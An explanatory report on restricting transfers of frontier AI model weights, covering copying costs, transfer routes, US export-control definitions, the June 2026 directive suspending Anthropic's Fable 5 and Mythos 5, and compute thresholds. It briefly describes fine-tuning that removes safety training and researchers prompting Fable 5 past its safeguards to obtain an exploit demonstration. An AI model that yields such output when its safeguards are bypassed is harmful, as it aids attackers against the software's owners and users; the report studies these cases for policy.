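# Restricting the transfer of frontier AI model weights to high-risk parties: scope, enforcement and effectiveness

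## What model weights are and how they reach other hands

Restrictions on the transfer of AI model weights limit who may receive the files of a trained AI model. Most are export controls, the laws states use to limit the spread of arms, sensitive machinery and technical knowledge. They mainly concern frontier models, those at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. The United States adopted a control of this kind in January 2025 and withdrew it that May. In June 2026 its Commerce Department used an older power to restrict foreign access to two models from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. Much of the disagreement about such rules stems from technical facts about what weights are, what a person needs to use them, and how easily copies spread.

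### Weights and architecture

An AI model is a program that carries out a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. The design and arrangement of those operations is the model's architecture. A newly designed model produces meaningless output until its developers train it. During training, they feed it large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that determine how much each operation counts. This explanation comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a short-lived American export control issued that January. The Bureau (BIS) is part of the Commerce Department and runs export controls on civilian technology.

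BIS controlled only the weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Developers often publish their architectures and supporting code, and a competent team can reverse engineer much of what they keep back. Producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. Someone who obtains the weights can skip that work, but a person with only the weights lacks the data, training code and experience that the original team can use to build the next model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that having the weights is "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars.

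### Open and closed release

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights to itself or shares them with chosen partners, and the public uses the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. Open-weight models are not necessarily open-source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

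Developers have options between keeping weights private and publishing them. The NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by the US government's telecommunications agency, describes "structured access", in which rules determine who may run a model, who may train it further and who may build it into other products. It also describes staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step while watching for harm.

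Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, passed through two of these stages in eleven days. According to Spheron, a company that rents out computing power, Moonshot unveiled the model with API access on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Until then every user had depended on Moonshot's servers. In November the company also published the weights of a successor on Hugging Face, the website where developers commonly post model files, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

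### What a holder of weights can do

A holder of the weights can run the model on its own machines for as long as it likes, with nobody watching. It can also copy the file, pass it on, or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples to change its behaviour. These abilities have many lawful uses. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the American military benefits from being able to run models on its own infrastructure, adapt them to classified material and let rival contractors maintain them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also cites outside scrutiny of models, academic research and the spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories as benefits.

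Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with as few as ten hostile examples, and a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that it takes only minutes and a few dozen examples. Özcan and colleagues describe a study which found that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for harmless purposes, and that standard tests often miss the change.

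*The Open-Weight Paradox* uses the same evidence to argue against restricting weights. The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own API, and it worked on the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as on the open Llama-2. The paper argues that keeping weights closed does not fix the underlying weakness, since most commercial providers let customers fine-tune hosted models. The experiment does show that closing the weights is not enough by itself, but closed weights still allow more control. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training examples, test the altered model and withdraw the service. Nobody can impose these controls on a person who fine-tunes a downloaded copy.

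With hosted access, the user works with a model that runs on someone else's servers. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer but, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* stresses, never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The developer can therefore place protections around the model as well as inside it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the protections that closed developers rely on, which are training, classifiers (separate programs that screen content) and the enforcement of usage policies. Someone who obtains the weights gets the effects of the training, but not the classifiers or the developer's power to close an account.

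A developer can also end hosted access. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals the use of its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both from all users in response. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have withdrawn them from people who had already downloaded them. Hosted access still lets a rival copy some of a model's capability by training its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation.

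### What else a holder needs

Running a model's weights requires chips, and the largest models need many of them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's description page, *Kimi K3*. vLLM is a free program for running large models, and its developers' post *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the model barely fits on one server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen B200 chips. A deployment guide from NVIDIA calls for 32 of the older H200 chips.

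Few people own such machines, but many can rent them. In November 2026 Spheron offered eight B300 chips at $53.92 an hour and 32 of the older H100 chips at $70.40. Renting the B300 chips at that price costs about $1,300 a day, or $470,000 a year. A small company, or a criminal group with some money, can afford that to run one copy of the model. Serving a large population or running thousands of copies at once takes many more chips, and access to them becomes a real limit. A cloud company can also close a renter's account, although another company may accept the customer.

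Software and skill are a smaller obstacle when the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives a few lines of commands for loading and serving the model. Those commands rely on a good deal of expert work, including the vLLM team's redesign of parts of its program to support Kimi K3's unusual architecture by release day. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have no such help and would have to obtain or reconstruct the architecture and the code that runs it. That would delay a capable state and might stop a small group altogether.

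### The arithmetic of copying

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the space that each one takes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, makes a file of one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time to send it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

- at 10 gigabits a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, about 13 minutes
- at 1 gigabit a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours

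Moonshot, for example, stores most of Kimi K3's weights at about four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, which would give 1.4 terabytes. The files that the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded total 1,560.94 gigabytes; the excess comes from the scaling factors that this compact format needs and from other overhead. Transferring the files takes about 21 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, three and a half hours at 1 gigabit, and a day and a half at 100 megabits, a speed many households have. These times assume that the sender has the whole connection to itself, so actual transfers take longer. The files also fit on a portable drive.

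Training a frontier model takes months and thousands of chips, but one person can move the resulting weights in an afternoon. When a customs officer seizes a crate of chips, the sender no longer has them. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and the copy works exactly as well and can be copied again. Nobody can recall a copy, and deleting one does not reveal how many others exist. For this reason, Bureau of Industry and Security officials treated a single diversion as an extreme risk, since a terrorist organisation with the weights of an advanced model could have permanent use of everything that model can do. Its advantage would not be permanent, because the copy would stay the same while developers built better models and defenders adapted.

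### The routes by which weights travel

A weight transfer is any act that gives another party a usable copy of a model's weights. The routes differ in how much say the developer has in the transfer and in what the developer can still do afterwards.

| Route | Does the developer choose it? | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Yes | No. It can take down its own page, but not the copies that others have made |
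| Delivery to a customer or cloud partner | Yes, usually by contract | In part. It can demand deletion, but can seldom prove that no copy remains |
| Storage in a foreign data centre | Yes | In part. It can erase its own files, but not a copy that someone made in the meantime |
| Access by employees | Yes, person by person | It can end the access, but cannot undo a copy already taken |
| Leak by someone with access | No | No |
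| Theft by an outsider | No | No |

Once a developer has published a model's weights, its only remaining control over users is the licence, which sets the terms of use. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 under its own licence. Such terms are hard to enforce against a user who ignores them. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese users put Meta's open-weight models to military use although the licence expressly forbade it.

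Developers deliver weights to other sites and store them abroad in the ordinary course of business. A developer can train a model under tight control in a few purpose-built clusters, but serving it to millions of customers is harder to control. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in the memory of shared machines, describes how this work spreads across rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites, while the weights stay unchanged for long periods. BIS accepted in 2025 that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. Every such site holds a complete working copy of the weights, so a developer may still be moving its weights across borders even if it sells only hosted access and its customers receive only answers.

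Weights can reach other parties through employees, because large teams build these models. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that many people have access to the weights, and its first line of defence is to limit access to those who need it, for as long as they need it. Under American law, letting a foreign employee see controlled technology can count as an export even if the file never leaves the building.

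Leaks and thefts happen against the developer's will, so a licensing rule can reduce them only indirectly, by making developers keep their weights secure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. The theft would then have the same effect as publication. The other routes can end the same way, since each additional holder of a copy might leak or lose it.

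### The grammar of export control

Export control law has five basic terms. The *item* is what is controlled, the *destination* is the country it goes to, the *end user* is the final recipient, and the *end use* is what that recipient will do with it. A *licence* is a government's permission for a transaction, often with conditions, and is separate from the licence a developer writes for its users. In the United States, these terms are used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers.

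The January 2025 control covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and BIS intended to refuse most applications except those for a list of partner countries. There was an exception for end users headquartered in those countries, provided they kept the weights secure. It also covered many of their sites elsewhere, so a British firm's data centre in a third country could qualify when a local firm's could not. The control did not cover published weights or access through an API.

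End use was central to the order to Anthropic. The order was an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for a stated transaction. Harvard Law Review reports that the letter relied on a provision about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but covered foreign nationals in general.

All of these controls work on parties that obey the law or that a government can catch. A large AI company has offices, staff and bank accounts within the government's reach, and it will normally apply for a licence or hold back. A thief won't apply, and neither will a group that downloads a comparable model from a developer in a country without such a rule. Any restriction on weights should therefore be judged by when it changes what a dangerous actor can do. If a hostile group lacks only the best closed weights, and every holder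 of them obeys the law, a restriction may keep a dangerous capability out of its hands. If the group can get something nearly as good elsewhere, or has no chips to run the model on, the same restriction may burden lawful users considerably without changing what the group can do.

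## Which acts count as a transfer

American export law covers some acts that give no other party a usable copy of the weights, such as a developer moving its own files to its own data centre abroad, and leaves out some that do, such as a sale between two Americans in Texas. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and treated a foreign user's access to a model on American servers as an export. Lawyers still disagree about whether it had the power to do so.

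### The legal terms

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first definition of *export* in the EAR is an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" in any manner, which covers uploads as well as parcels.

A *deemed export* is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident (green card holder).

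A *release* happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which introduced the present wording, explains that the inspection must actually reveal technology or source code, so a foreign visitor's glance at a machine is not necessarily a release.

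Once an item is abroad, moving it to another foreign country is a *reexport*. Changing its end user or end use within the same country is an *in-country transfer*. For example, if a Danish hospital had a licence to run a model for reading scans and then used it for drug design, that would be an in-country transfer, even though the file had not moved.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use, and most goods leave the United States without one. BIS stopped enforcing ECCN 4E091, its control on model weights, in May 2025. As a result, Commerce had no general rule to apply to a frontier model a year later and had to use a special letter.

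### Testing the definitions on weights

Emailing or uploading a weights file to a customer in another country is plainly an export. The harder cases involve people and storage.

An American developer that lets an Indian engineer on a work visa handle its weights in California makes a deemed export if the weights count as technology, but probably not if they count as *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. BIS leaves object code out of its definition of a deemed export, though sending it abroad is still an export. Weights resemble object code in that they are numbers that a machine uses and nobody can read, but commentators lean towards calling them technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes them as "the actual technology item itself", and the Harvard Law Review concludes that access to them is probably a release.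 BIS also placed its 2025 control on weights in the part of its list reserved for technology.

In 2016 BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because it reveals nothing. An engineer whose account can open the weights but who never opens them has legally received nothing, although a security team would still worry about the account.

If a British laboratory lawfully holds American weights and a researcher there from a third country works on them, this counts as a deemed reexport under US law. BIS exempts some of these cases, including those of permanent employees who are nationals only of countries on a list of close American allies, if they work in those countries or the United States. For other nationalities, one route to an exemption requires the employer to screen staff for ties to countries under an American arms embargo.

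Storing weights on a foreign server is an export even if the developer owns the server and nobody else accesses the file. Encrypted storage is exempt if the file is unclassified, the encryption is end-to-end and meets a federal standard or an equivalent, no third party has the means of decrypting the file, and the developer does not deliberately store it in an arms-embargoed country. An encrypted backup can meet these conditions. They would be much harder to meet for a copy in use, because a server has to decrypt the weights to run them, and the server often belongs to a cloud company.

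BIS also considers a hacker who uses a password to take technology from a database to be responsible for the release. The owner is not responsible unless they conspired with the hacker or knew what would happen. Handing over the password can also require permission. An employee who gives a foreign buyer the login to a weights store, knowing that the buyer will take the file without a licence, is in the same legal position as one who hands over the file.

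The largest gap in export controls is that sending technology to a person in the United States who is not a foreign person does not count as an export of any kind. Export controls would therefore not apply if an American planning a biological attack received a closed model's weights in Ohio, though other laws might.

| Act | Does another party get a usable copy? | Status under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
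| Sending the file to a customer abroad | Yes | Export |
| The customer sends it on to a third country | Yes | Reexport |
| The customer gives it to another firm in the same country | Yes | In-country transfer |
| A foreign engineer works on the weights in the United States | Only if the engineer can copy them | Deemed export, if weights are technology |
| Keeping a working copy in the developer's own data centre abroad | No | Export |
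| Keeping an encrypted backup there | No | Not an export, if it meets the four conditions |
| Giving the file to an American in the United States | Yes | Not an export |
| Answering a foreign user's prompt from an American server | No | Disputed |

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The dispute over prompts began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity under a programme called Project Glasswing. The law firm HSF Kramer dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, but it seems to mean an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class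 Model* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went to those who already had access to the Preview.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The finding reached the government. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic maintained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

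In a letter Anthropic received on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to obtain a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, reprinted in NewsTimes as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

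The order took effect immediately, and HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so it could collect data on citizenship and nationality.

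The order reduced danger only to the extent that the bypass gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government has published nothing to contradict it. If the result is right, the shutdown did not keep attackers from anything this technique would have given them. Officials may have feared a broader bypass that would unlock the model's full abilities. Nobody had found one, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

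After daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Its main provision, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restriction on Fable 5 in place.

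Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### The two legal grounds

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has fairly regularly used is-informed letters, which are private notices, to stop American firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. BIS can send one without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The earlier letters typically concerned named buyers and goods that would physically leave the country, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

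One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on was section 744.22 of the EAR (15 C.F.R. 744.22). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that paragraph (b) lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported cyberattack abilities give that finding some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for turning it into a worldwide requirement. Such a requirement also covers people with no apparent link to military intelligence in those countries, such as a Canadian programmer. Commerce could answer that the provision covers diversion, and that an intelligence service can open an account in Canada as easily as at home. That argument would support checks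 on accounts in many countries, but it is a weaker basis for refusing the British government's own testing institute.

The second provision was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes the EAR. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 4817 also requires interagency review and public notice before the government identifies such a technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office on 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed those steps. They also asked for the facts behind the military-intelligence finding and whether other models had the same abilities.

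Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed at a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and said that an is-informed letter did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). That may be right for a letter under section 744.22, but it does not explain how Commerce could also rely on a statute with its own procedure. Kessler added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409.

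### The argument that hosted access is an export

Whatever the merits of these two provisions, each gives Commerce power over exports, and Anthropic's customers were only sending prompts to a hosted model. Commerce has not published its legal reasoning. The wording of the letter implies an argument along these lines:

1. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are items that the EAR cover, as software or as technology.
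2. BIS may require a licence, by letter, for exports of such an item that carry an unacceptable military-intelligence risk.
3. When a foreign person prompts the model and receives an answer, Anthropic transmits or releases the item to that person.
4. Transmitting an item abroad, or releasing it to a foreign person, is an export, a reexport or a deemed export.
5. Anthropic therefore needs a licence before it lets any foreign person use the models.

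The fourth step largely restates the definitions, and the objections to the second concern how far section 744.22 extends. The first step is uncertain. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. The definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word did not refer to AI.

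Most of the dispute is about the third step, because the customers received only the model's answers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The second letter expressly exempted the foreign employees of approved companies, who would only have been using the model, which suggests that Commerce rejected this distinction.

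### Earlier rulings on cloud services

BIS had considered hosted software several times before, and each time it had treated the provider as selling a service.

In the first ruling, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) concluded that renting out computing power for customers to store data or run programs was not subject to the EAR. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) observes that this ruling and a second one in January 2011, on cloud computing and deemed exports, placed the burden of compliance on the user. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found the reasoning untidy and saw "no clear victor" in the two rulings.

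The third opinion is the closest to the case of a hosted model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) replied to a company whose customers used all the features of its software in the cloud without ever downloading it. The export lawyer DeButts (2014) read the reply as completing the guidance on how firms could offer such services abroad without an export licence. If using a program on someone else's server does not export it, it is hard to see why using a model that way would.

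Under the 2016 rule, potential access is not a release. BIS also stated in the rule that the EAR generally do not control services as such. One exception is that the current regulations cover some activities of Americans that support foreign military intelligence. Commerce might use such an exception to stop Anthropic from serving a Chinese military intelligence unit, but the exception would not justify a licence requirement for every foreigner.

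BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of this laborious reconstruction does not create a deemed export, the possibility of extracting a model's abilities through prompts should not either. The comparison does not help with users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. For those users, the test is what Anthropic sends them, which is only the model's answers.

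None of this binds Commerce as firmly as a statute would. Advisory opinions answer particular questions from particular companies, and an agency can change its position if it explains why. But businesses had relied on these opinions for years, and all three were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, so a letter that gave no reasons for the change would probably not satisfy a court.

### The government's best reply

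A rival can use hosted access to distil a model, which means training another model on its answers, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Distillation takes a massive number of questions, so someone who asks Fable 5 to check a contract has not extracted enough to train another model. The risk of distillation is therefore a better argument for limiting bulk querying than for banning all foreign users.

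A stronger reply is that a provider may release technology through the model's answers, even if the weights stay in the United States. Suppose a user asks for a working attack on a particular system and the model supplies it. Rozenshtein argues that the information sent to the user may count as technology, since the EAR already cover some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks. The old cloud opinions leave room for this argument. According to DeButts's summary, the 2009 ruling protects a provider only as long as it does not export controlled software or technology.

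This argument covers only the dangerous answers, because a translation or a summary of a court case contains no controlled technology. To justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick restricted the models without mentioning particular outputs, and that an answer the model has not yet written is only potentially accessible.

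The theory is therefore most convincing when applied to a specific output, such as a working exploit sent to a user abroad, and much less convincing as a reason to treat every conversation as an export.

### Congress and the courts

In January 2026, before the letter, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items that the EAR cover. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take it as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The evidence is modest, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is little guide to what Congress meant in 2018. Still, the bill would have been much less necessary if existing law already covered remote access.

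Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Anthropic was not a party to the case. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the federal court in Washington, DC to set the order aside, and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement in the meantime.

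In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, Legion argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that treating hosted access as a release does not follow from the statute or the regulations. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also argues that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate law on economic sanctions shields from some controls.

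Commerce withdrew the restriction a week after Legion filed its complaint. HSF Kramer, writing shortly afterwards, reported no ruling. The withdrawal made a ruling less likely, because federal courts generally do not decide disputes that have ended. They can make an exception when the government could easily repeat what it did, and Kessler's remarks to Congress would help Legion argue for one.

### What follows for weights

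The arguments against the June order are much weaker when a company hands over the weights themselves, because the recipient then has the item itself, not just potential access. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control. The June order was therefore easier to defend where it applied to any foreign employees who worked directly with the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

A control limited to weights would not have interrupted the public service, because customers never receive the weights. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein warns that it might have shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards, and that over time it would make it hard for American laboratories to hire foreign talent. Lutnick's second letter avoided the first problem for Mythos 5 by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees.

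Such a control would also affect services hosted abroad. If a developer moves its model from a server in Virginia to one in Singapore, a user in Singapore notices little difference, but the weights have left the country, which is an export on any reading of the rules.

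## Which models are covered

A restriction on weight transfers needs a rule for which models it covers. A government can measure the computation used in training, test what a model can do, name particular models, or compare a closed model with the best one already public. The US control of January 2025 used both training computation and a comparison with public models, while the June 2026 letter to Anthropic named two models.

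| Method | What someone must measure | Who can measure it | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations spent on training | The developer | Misses efficient models, catches wasteful ones |
| Tested capability | Performance on dangerous tasks | The developer or a government institute | Underrates a model if the tests are weak |
| Named model | Nothing, once officials have chosen | Officials | Misses rivals and successors |
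| Comparison with public models | The gap between a closed model and the best open one | Anyone with access to both | Changes with the choice of benchmarks |

### How ECCN 4E091 defined a controlled model

An Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) identifies an entry on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of specifically controlled items. In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security used this entry for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

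The count covered every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and selecting data. BIS gave a formula for a simple model with N weights. Processing one item of training data takes 2N operations to produce an output and another 4N to work out how to adjust the weights, so training on D items takes 6ND operations. For a language model the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a trillion weights would reach the line after this much text:

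10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 17 trillion tokens

Some large models use only part of their weights on each token. A model that uses a tenth of its weights could train on about ten times as much text before reaching the training-compute threshold as a model of the same size that uses all of them.

Operations used to fine-tune a closed model counted towards its total. A model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and adapted for a customer with another 10²⁵ would have exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold. BIS was more lenient towards models built from published weights, which stayed outside the control unless the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 per cent of the training operations. (BIS's published explanation of the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.) Even the lower figure is a fifth of the computation that brought a new closed model under control, so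 ordinary adaptation of an open model would not have come near it.

BIS also anticipated that a developer might use a large model to generate training data for a small one. If more than ten per cent of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it. For example, if a company spent 3 × 10²⁶ operations training a large closed model and 2 × 10²⁵ training a small one mostly on the large one's answers, the small model would have counted as using more than 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

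In principle, the same provision covered a closed model that a rival had distilled from Claude. But the rival would have needed to know how much computation Anthropic had used, and AI companies usually keep that secret.

### Licences and foreign-made weights

The licence requirement applied worldwide, but BIS would presume approval for eighteen partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and presume denial for everywhere else. Companies based in the partner countries could often use the exception for secure recipients instead of applying, so the presumption of approval mattered mostly to other recipients there, such as an Indian company's office in Germany.

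BIS also waived the deemed export requirement for employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country, so an Indian engineer at a Californian laboratory could have worked on controlled weights without a licence. The June 2026 letter at first had no such exemption.

The control also covered some weights produced abroad by foreign companies. Under a *foreign direct product rule*, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with certain American technology. BIS applied such a rule to model weights. If a data centre contained advanced chips or servers that the EAR already covered, any model trained there with at least 10²⁶ operations was subject to the EAR too. A French company that trained a closed model in Paris on such chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Brazilian customer, and BIS would have reviewed the application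 with a presumption of denial. The company would still have needed the licence if it had finished the training on other hardware.

Without this rule, a developer could have avoided the control by training abroad. Even with the rule, a developer could have avoided it by publishing the weights, because the control did not cover published weights. The French company would have needed a licence to sell its weights to a Brazilian firm, but could have published them without one.

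### BIS's reasons, and the rescission

The Bureau of Industry and Security called compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that, for a given architecture, more training computation goes with better performance. It also noted that developers set a computing budget before training starts. A company can therefore know whether its model will need a licence before building it.

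BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. First, companies already stored models below that level around the world, and foreign suppliers offered similar ones, so a lower threshold would have achieved little. Second, government experts expected the next generation of models, at about that level, to make it significantly easier to carry out activities that BIS considered threats to national security, such as developing weapons of mass destruction and mounting cyberattacks. Officials hoped that delaying the spread of each new generation would give them time to learn its risks and develop protections. They said they would consider better measures of capability as these became available.

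The threshold therefore had to mark both the level at which models become dangerous and the level above which foreigners had no comparable models. In January 2025 BIS believed 10²⁶ operations was about right for both, but the two levels could diverge over time.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the whole rule, and BIS said it would not enforce it in the meantime. Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, a law firm's summary, calls 4E091 part of the first export controls ever placed on model weights and reports the administration's view that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations. The rule also required licences for advanced chips worldwide, so these objections are little evidence of what officials thought about which model weights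 it covered. Baker McKenzie's *BIS begins rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS planned a formal notice of rescission but gave no date for a replacement and did not describe its contents.

### How a fixed compute line ages

While the rule was still pending, one of the best-known closed models fell below its threshold. Anthropic said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (reported in Willison, 2025). The company expected its future models to be much bigger.

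In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The company's figures include the later stages of training as well as the first, as 4E091 would have required. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

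Some leading models might still have been covered. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. The provision on training data might also have covered some smaller models trained on the output of larger ones. But a model that met no part of the test could have gone to a customer in almost any country without a licence under 4E091, however capable it was.

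The same discussion shows how hard it is for outsiders to estimate training compute. Nesov had estimated that training the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold, but later concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that several of them probably fell below it. An agency that uses a compute threshold depends on the developer's own count unless it can inspect the developer's records.

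The line ages because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If an ability took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025, the number needed after *t* years is 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ:

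- January 2025: 10²⁶ operations
- January 2026: 1.7 × 10²⁵
- January 2027: 2.8 × 10²⁴

By the start of 2027, a developer could produce a model as capable as those that worried BIS with about a thirty-sixth of the computation. This estimate uses an average rate of efficiency gains across many abilities, and progress on a particular dangerous skill may be slower. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, the computation required would fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations over the same two years.

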